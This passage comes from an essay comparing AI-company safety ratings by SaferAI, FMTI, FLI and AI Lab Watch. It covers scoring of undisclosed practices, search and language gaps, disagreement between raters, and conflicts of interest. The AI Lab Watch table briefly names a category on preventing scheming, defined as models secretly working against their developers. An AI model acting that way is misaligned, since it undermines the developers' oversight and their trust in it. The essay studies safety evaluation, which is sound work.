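The pilot scores suggest that some of this may have happened. Companies seldom publish documents proving that they lack a good practice, so known-only scores should be fairly high. Yet Meta and Alibaba Cloud scored about 0.14, so the scorers may have entered many missing documents as known zeros. The formula also can't score a part of the index that has no evidence, because it would divide by zero. Counting such a part as 0 would also lower the average. Mushkani leaves the detailed rules to a public codebook, so the scorers may have had clearer instructions than the rubric gives.

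A rater can avoid the problem by recording a reason for every gap. Suppose A admits that it lacks two of the six undocumented practices, and a third doesn't apply to it. The rater now has nine relevant indicators, of which six are known and three are still unknown. A's lower bound is 0.40, its known-only score 0.60, its upper bound 0.73 and its coverage 67%. A's large lead over B on the known-only score has disappeared, although A's conduct hasn't changed.

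### How three raters treat silence

SaferAI is the strictest rater because it gives 0% for any subject missing from a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of the twelve companies 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%.

SaferAI reads only frameworks, so its scorers are unlikely to overlook a relevant passage. One of their criteria is whether a company justifies leaving out a risk, which could help them tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Cohere explained that it left out self-replicating AI because the methods for studying the danger were immature, but it still scored no more than 10% on that criterion.

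The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) lets companies earn a point without having the answer. A developer that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity its training used. Under the 2025 rules, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure. A company whose contract forbids disclosure can generally earn the point too, as long as it is clear about the obligation.

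Writer earned all five points for usage data, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Writer and IBM had both explained that they lacked important information from the businesses that deploy their models. Giving credit for such an explanation is defensible in a transparency index, because readers learn why the figure is missing. A rater who wants to measure safe conduct should be more reluctant to give it, since a developer that doesn't know how people use its model will have trouble noticing misuse.

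A company that declines to answer gets no point. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publish the information for 33 indicators, and Anthropic described the information for 27 as proprietary. These answers score the same as silence, but they are more useful to a reader because they make it unlikely that the team overlooked a document.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets its reviewers decide how to score a practice that no document shows. When FLI staff find nothing, they write "Not Mentioned" in a grading sheet, which accurately describes the documents without implying that the practice is absent. FLI concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose.

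Its reviewers drew different conclusions from missing evidence on governance and accountability. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that these companies also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three received an F in the domain, while Alibaba Cloud, which had a documented case of retaliation, received a D-. A reader could reasonably think that the reviewers penalized missing evidence more than a known failure. Alibaba may have earned the higher grade on other indicators, but the published remarks don't explain it.

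### Should silence cost a company points?

If a rater doesn't lower a company's score for silence, companies with something to hide will keep quiet. For example, if every silent company received the average score, any company that expected to score below average would do better by publishing nothing.

The known-only score also gives companies a reason not to publish evidence of mediocre practices. If Company A published a fifth document, showing a mediocre practice worth 0.3, its known-only score would fall from 0.90 to 0.78, while its lower bound would rise from 0.36 to 0.39.

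Another argument is accountability. The AI Pluralism Index gives no credit for private assurances or for documents behind a login or a confidentiality agreement, because the people affected by the technology can't inspect them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

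A company may, however, have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as its defenses against theft. Penalties for silence also favor large companies with staff to write policies. Mushkani admits that the index may undercount internal practices and that companies could game it by publishing policies they don't follow. A penalty for silence is clearly unfair when the rater has missed something the company published.

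These objections are strong for some indicators and weak for others, so a single rule for every gap makes little sense. One test is whether competitors have published an answer without obvious harm. Most companies in the 2025 FMTI have done so for their protection of model weights, so security is a poor excuse for disclosing nothing about it. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed training data, but the other developers' licensing contracts may forbid this, and a rater should find out before treating their silence as reluctance.

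The rater should also send each company a list of the gaps before publishing. A company that has already published the answer has good reason to point it out, so if it doesn't, the rater can be more confident that the search was adequate. The company may still have a good practice it hasn't disclosed, or it may have none. The rater can fairly deny credit in either case, provided it describes the result as a lack of public evidence, not as a finding of bad conduct.

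### What human and AI searchers miss

FMTI's team tested how much an ordinary search misses. For the six companies that had not written their own 2025 reports, the team looked for public information on all 100 indicators. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 did the same search separately. It could make up to ten web searches for each indicator, mainly on the companies' own sites, and read the PDFs it found. The team then compared the results.

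On an average of eight indicators per company, the agent missed information that the humans had found, and on an average of 13 it found more than they did. The table gives the averages for each part of the index.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Humans found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, labour and computing used to build the model | 34 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model itself | 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
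| Use of the model and its effects | 36 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Whole index | 100 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

Wan and colleagues think the humans did better on the first part because the answers are usually deep inside a few technical reports, which someone has to read closely. Information about a model's use is more likely to be scattered over many pages, and the agent was better at finding it. A rater could therefore have people read the long reports and an agent search help pages, usage policies and announcements.

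The agent also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. The humans mostly erred by missing relevant passages. The team checked everything the agent found and did all the published scoring itself, so Anthropic's model did not set Anthropic's score.

Relying on a human search would not necessarily have lowered each company's score by 13 points, because additional information often fails to satisfy an indicator, and sometimes the humans had already found enough. The test also can't detect information that both searches missed. Even so, a rater who relies on a few people with a search engine should expect to miss a lot. Claude 4 dates from 2025, and a newer model would probably miss less.

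### Chinese documents and Chinese law

A search can also fail because the document is in another language. In the 2025 FMTI, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29 points, while the US companies averaged 43, or 36.5 without IBM. The difference came mostly from indicators on how people use the models, the models' effects and how the company is held accountable. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be harder to find with English searches on Google, so a Chinese-speaking team member did an extra round of searching.

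The agent's results partly support this concern. Of the 36 indicators about use and effects, the agent found more than the humans on 14 for Alibaba, the most for any company, but on only five for DeepSeek. It also found more on 12 for Mistral, which is French. Chinese-language documents therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Alibaba and Mistral may just spread their information over more pages.

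Mushkani likewise warns that the AI Pluralism Index inherits a bias towards companies with English documents, and plans targeted searches in other major languages for later releases. Until then, a low coverage figure for a Chinese or Korean company may partly reflect which languages the scorers can read. Raters could at least publish which languages they searched in.

An indicator may assume American or European institutions, a problem that translation doesn't solve. One FMTI indicator covers how a developer works with government bodies after releasing a model, and Wan and colleagues note that Chinese companies may do this through channels the indicator doesn't include. US companies often make voluntary public commitments, whereas Chinese companies may pay more attention to draft laws and government standards. FLI therefore gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each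 domain. FLI suggests that different regulatory expectations may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese rules require companies to file information about their algorithms, assess security before release, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Some technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether companies have met the binding rules. A Chinese company may therefore have given the authorities a detailed assessment that no foreign rater can read.

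How far this should affect a score depends on the indicator. If a Chinese company has published no policy on labelling AI-generated content, its legal duty to label it is some reason to think that it does so anyway, and a rater can check its products. But the law gives a rater little reason to assume that companies run unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities where the grading sheet has empty cells. According to FLI's summary, no binding national rule explicitly addresses the gravest risks from advanced AI. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. A 2022 regulation in Shenzhen requires risk assessments for some AI applications, but it doesn't apply to the models of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, because those companies are based elsewhere.

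FLI writes that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Its reviewers evidently gave these companies some credit for working under strict rules. That is reasonable if the rating is meant to measure how well the public is protected and there is evidence that the companies comply. A rating of what companies do voluntarily should give little credit for obeying the law in any country. A rater who applies this standard to Alibaba's content labels should also apply it to the safety frameworks and model reports that California has required of large US developers since January 2026.

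## Why do ratings of the same company disagree?

SaferAI scored Meta's safety framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. AI Lab Watch gave the same companies 5% and 20%, and FLI's summer 2026 index gave them a D+ and a C. The two companies look about equally careful in SaferAI's ratings, but Google DeepMind looks far ahead in AI Lab Watch's. The ratings disagree partly because the raters treat missing evidence differently, and also because they read different documents, asked different questions and worked at different times.

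### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI assesses only companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes in more detail how the company models risks and will monitor a model after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to a particular catastrophe), the highest of the twelve companies.

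AI Lab Watch rated companies on what they had done about extreme risks, and accepted any public information as evidence. An archived copy of the scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), shows what caused the gap in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's total score was 21%.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
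| Preventing scheming (models secretly working against their developers) | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 5% | About 16 |

Nearly half the gap comes from risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta had published little about such tests, and its account of testing Llama 4 gave no scores. SaferAI would have ignored the test results even if Meta had published them in full. SaferAI also ignores published safety research, which made up about 85% of Meta's total on AI Lab Watch.

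The weights have little to do with this gap. Google DeepMind leads in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead, and equal weights would give Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 4%. Weights matter more in SaferAI's rating because the two companies' totals are close. Meta leads on three of SaferAI's four dimensions but trails by seven points on risk treatment. Google DeepMind would score higher overall if risk treatment counted for a little over a third of the total instead of a quarter and the other dimensions shared the rest equally.

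FLI's reviewers consider more kinds of evidence than either of the other raters. They put Google DeepMind two to four grade steps ahead on risk assessment, current harms, existential safety and information sharing. The gap is one step, from C to C-, in the Safety Frameworks domain, which covers the type of document SaferAI reads. Most of the disagreement between FLI and SaferAI therefore comes from subjects SaferAI doesn't rate.

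The two raters still rank the companies' frameworks in opposite orders. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) agreed with SaferAI that Meta's threat modelling was strong, but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. In its winter 2025 edition, FLI also found that Meta had set its threshold for triggering safeguards too high. SaferAI gives credit for having a threshold without judging whether it is in the right place, whereas FLI's experts may lower a grade for a badly placed one.

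Two companies' scores can both change with the date of the rating while the gap between them stays nearly the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06, a difference of 0.70. A year later, both scored higher and the difference was 0.69.

Dates matter more for individual parts of a rating than for the overall score. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet from July 2025, uses SaferAI's criteria and gives Meta 33% and Google DeepMind 17% for risk identification. In SaferAI's later study, the figures are 23% and 22%. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime. Meta's score may instead have fallen because SaferAI's team rechecked other companies' scores for consistency whenever one company changed its framework. Meta's overall score fell by only one point, from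 the 22% that MLex (2025) reported in July 2025 to 21% in the later study.

### What a study of ESG ratings found

Investors have faced the same problem for longer with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings of 924 companies in 2014 by six ESG agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means the ratings line up perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99.

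The researchers divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope divergence arises when agencies consider different subjects. One may count lobbying, for example, while another leaves it out.
- Measurement divergence arises when agencies judge the same subject by different indicators. One may judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Weight divergence arises when agencies give the same subject different importance.

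To separate the effects of measurement, scope and weights, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories, such as labor practices. They scored each agency in each category by averaging its indicators, then used regression to estimate how much weight the agency in effect gave to each category. The estimated weights reproduced the agencies' actual ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, so the researchers could use them to compare the agencies. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. The results were similar with a different set of categories and with data from 2017.

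These shares depend on which indicators are treated as covering the same subject. The researchers point out that if they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common, and all the disagreement would have counted as a difference in scope. Matching by subject is more sensible, but it requires judgment.

Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect: an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. After they allowed for differences between companies and categories, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Something similar could happen at FLI, where the same reviewer may grade a company in several domains, or at SaferAI, where one researcher did the first scoring for three of the four dimensions. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains, and readers can't tell from the published grades whether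 reviewers' good opinion of the company as a whole contributed.

#### Applying the categories to AI

For Meta and Google DeepMind, the disagreement seems to come mainly from scope, since it mostly disappears when FLI and SaferAI both judge frameworks. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from measurement, because the raters look for different things in similar texts. Weights matter least, as with the ESG ratings, except when two companies have nearly the same score.

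But the comparison with ESG ratings has limits. Investors buy ESG ratings as competing measures of roughly the same thing, even if the agencies define good performance differently. The AI raters openly measure different things. FMTI scores disclosure and SaferAI scores written commitments, so some of their disagreement is intentional. The ESG study also compared ratings from the same year, whereas the AI ratings come from different dates.

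The researchers' method wouldn't work for AI companies, because a regression can't estimate the weights of FLI's 37 indicators from only nine companies. FLI's reviewers also choose their own weights within each domain, so readers can't tell from a published grade whether a reviewer thought a practice was poor or unimportant. However, SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can trace many disagreements directly.

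A rough comparison is possible for the five companies that all four ratings cover.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | FMTI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in FMTI) | 20% | 21% | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.32 | 31 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 0.65 | 14 |

The correlations between pairs of ratings range from 0.68, for SaferAI and FMTI, to 0.94, for AI Lab Watch and FLI. They are higher than most of those in the ESG study, but they are based on only five companies, and Anthropic and xAI strongly influence them. All four raters put Anthropic first and xAI last, but they disagree about the order in between. SaferAI and FLI put OpenAI second, while AI Lab Watch and FMTI put Google second.

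Comparing the ratings with later incidents would be a better test of validity. With so few companies, though, one company's bad year could decide the result. The test would also have to use incidents that come to light whether or not the company looks for them. Otherwise, the companies with the best monitoring would seem the most dangerous.

### Why agreement can mislead

AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) agree closely partly because they share evidence. FLI draws on SaferAI for its Safety Frameworks domain and on AI Lab Watch's list of publications for technical safety research, one of the four indicators in its Existential Safety domain. FLI adds newer research and companies missing from the list. If its reviewers weighed the indicators in each domain equally, the Safety Frameworks domain and the research indicator would together make up about 21% of a company's overall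 grade (1/6 and 1/24, respectively). SaferAI also cites AI Lab Watch when it reports that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

Agreement between raters is less informative when they share evidence. Suppose each of two raters has a 10% chance of overlooking an important passage. If they search independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If the second rater relies entirely on the first one's file, that chance rises to 10%, and their matching scores will look like confirmation.

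Another concern is that the July 2025 evidence sheets include percentage scores, which could easily have influenced reviewers who saw them before grading. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives Anthropic 48% and Meta 15%. FLI says that it leaves all scoring to its reviewers, and the 2026 panel did disagree with SaferAI on Meta and Google DeepMind, so the shared material has not determined the grades.

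Even raters who work separately rely on the same company documents. If a system card misreports a test, every rater who trusts the card will repeat the error, and four matching scores would all rest on the same unverified claim by the company.

### When scorers agree with one another

FMTI provides the clearest figures on reliability. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers for each indicator disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions. The agreement rate was 89.4%, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023.

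Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Before the companies responded to their draft scores, they had earned about 31 points on average. Two people who awarded points at random, each at that rate, would agree about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes the agreement expected by chance:

(0.894 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75

For a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, researchers generally prefer values above 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Berg and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.55 for the six ESG agencies. FMTI's 0.75 is respectable by this standard, but its scorers had an easier task because they were one team applying the same rules to the same evidence.

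The agreement rate doesn't capture mistakes made before scoring. If FMTI's team overlooks a web page, both scorers will correctly give a 0 based on the evidence they have. The rate also doesn't show that a disclosure is true. Two scorers can agree that IBM has disclosed the cost of training its model without either knowing what IBM spent.

A rater can also make scoring more reliable by asking narrower questions, but some important questions are broad. For example, experts may reasonably disagree about whether a company's staff feel safe reporting a danger. FLI gives its reviewers freedom to judge such questions, and acknowledges that this freedom conflicts with full consistency between reviewers. For a question about culture, seven informed opinions may be more valid than a yes/no answer that everyone agrees on, even though readers can't see how much the seven disagree.

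### Biases in the documents

#### Companies that publish more

A company with a large research staff can score well on any indicator that rewards publishing more. AI Lab Watch gave safety research 14% of its total weight, but research supplied more than a third of Google DeepMind's score. Size helps less when a rater asks a fixed list of questions. In the 2025 FMTI, Writer and AI21 Labs scored higher than the much larger Google and Amazon, and all five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a very high one.

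#### Writing to the rubric

Companies can also write documents to fit a rater's criteria. SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for each of its 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company could respond by changing its practice and describing the change, or by just adding the recommended sentences. Berg and colleagues warn that executives whose pay depends on an ESG rating might similarly "hit the target" but "miss the point".

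Stable criteria make it easier to follow a company over time, but they also make it easier for the company to tailor what it publishes to the rubric. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed, and FLI carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition. FMTI replaced so many indicators that companies had less chance to prepare, but its scores are now hard to compare across years. A rater could compromise by keeping most indicators and announcing a few new ones only after the evidence window closes. Companies might complain that they had no chance to publish the answers, but the new indicators would measure what they disclose without prompting.

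Disagreement between raters can make ratings harder to game. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because a single standard would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. The drawback of disagreement is that companies receive mixed signals about what to improve. This drawback seems smaller in AI, since SaferAI and FLI both want measurable thresholds and independent audits, even though they rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently.

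#### Old evidence

By December 2026, all of these ratings are somewhat out of date. FLI's grades rely on evidence at least six months old. AI Lab Watch's scores are at least 15 months old, and FMTI's current edition covers the flagship models of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4. FLI notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in Stelling and colleagues' study may not be SaferAI's latest.

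A company's rank can change considerably in six months. xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in FLI's winter 2025 edition, but by summer Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Some of this probably reflects what the companies did, as FLI's reviewers credited Meta with more testing. The evidence also changed, because xAI answered FLI's winter survey but not the summer one.

A rater can reduce this problem by printing the evidence cut-off, the model version and the framework version beside each score. Anyone combining ratings should check these first. An investor who averaged the four columns above would mix Meta's 2025 record with its 2026 record.

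### Raters' own ties to companies and causes

SaferAI's help with G42's framework is the clearest conflict of interest in these ratings. G42 publicly credited SaferAI and METR with helping to shape the framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes, one to the list of companies and one to the sentence that reports G42's third place, but the table of results does not mention it.

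Removing G42 would change the other results only slightly. The median would still be 18%, and Meta would move up to third. The problem is G42's own score of 24%, though outsiders can check it using the published reasoning. It would be better still to have someone outside SaferAI score G42, or to list it separately.

FMTI had a different kind of conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, began working at Google in October 2025. According to a note on the paper's first page, the team had finalised all the scores by then, Klyman took no further part, and another author, Rishi Bommasani, reviewed Klyman's contributions. The disclosure is prominent and specific, but the paper's timeline groups final scoring, validation by companies and writing into one period from September to December, so readers can't confirm from it exactly when scoring ended. Google scored 41, almost the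 same as the average.

Stein-Perlman had no comparable ties at the start. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* described the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. This protected it from pressure from a funder or employer, but the scores depended heavily on Stein-Perlman's judgment.

FLI chose its panel members partly for their lack of conflicts of interest and publishes their biographies. Some members still have strong public positions on the subjects they grade. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the index covers companies' policy engagement. FLI also gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which FLI organised. All of this is public, and people who study AI risk will have opinions about it. Publishing a score without the survey and statement indicators would show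 readers how much those indicators affect the result.

### When different ratings complement each other

Stelling and colleagues respond to the Meta example by saying that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. This explanation is convincing for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. Meta can promise about as much in its framework as Google DeepMind does while publishing far less evidence of testing, so 21% and 5% can both be fair scores.

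The explanation that raters assess different things is less convincing when FLI and SaferAI judge the same subject. If one prefers Meta's framework and the other Google DeepMind's, they may have read different versions or valued different qualities, but one may also have made a mistake. A reader has to check the frameworks to find out. SaferAI's reasoning makes this fairly easy, whereas FLI publishes only selected remarks from its reviewers.

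Stein-Perlman gave a more modest defense of the numbers. The last version of AI Lab Watch called its scores and weights "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman argued that the numbers were much better than nothing and that more cautious alternatives would convey less information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the parts worth reading. Scores are useful for this if readers go on to read the explanations.

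Investors may prefer to average several ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues found that ESG scores contain useful information, especially about stock returns, even though they disagree. Averaging works best when raters make independent errors, since these tend to cancel out. It won't correct an error that FLI took from SaferAI's evidence, or one that both took from a company's own document. Averaging SaferAI's 21% and AI Lab Watch's 5% would also give Meta 13%, which describes neither its written commitments nor its record of testing.
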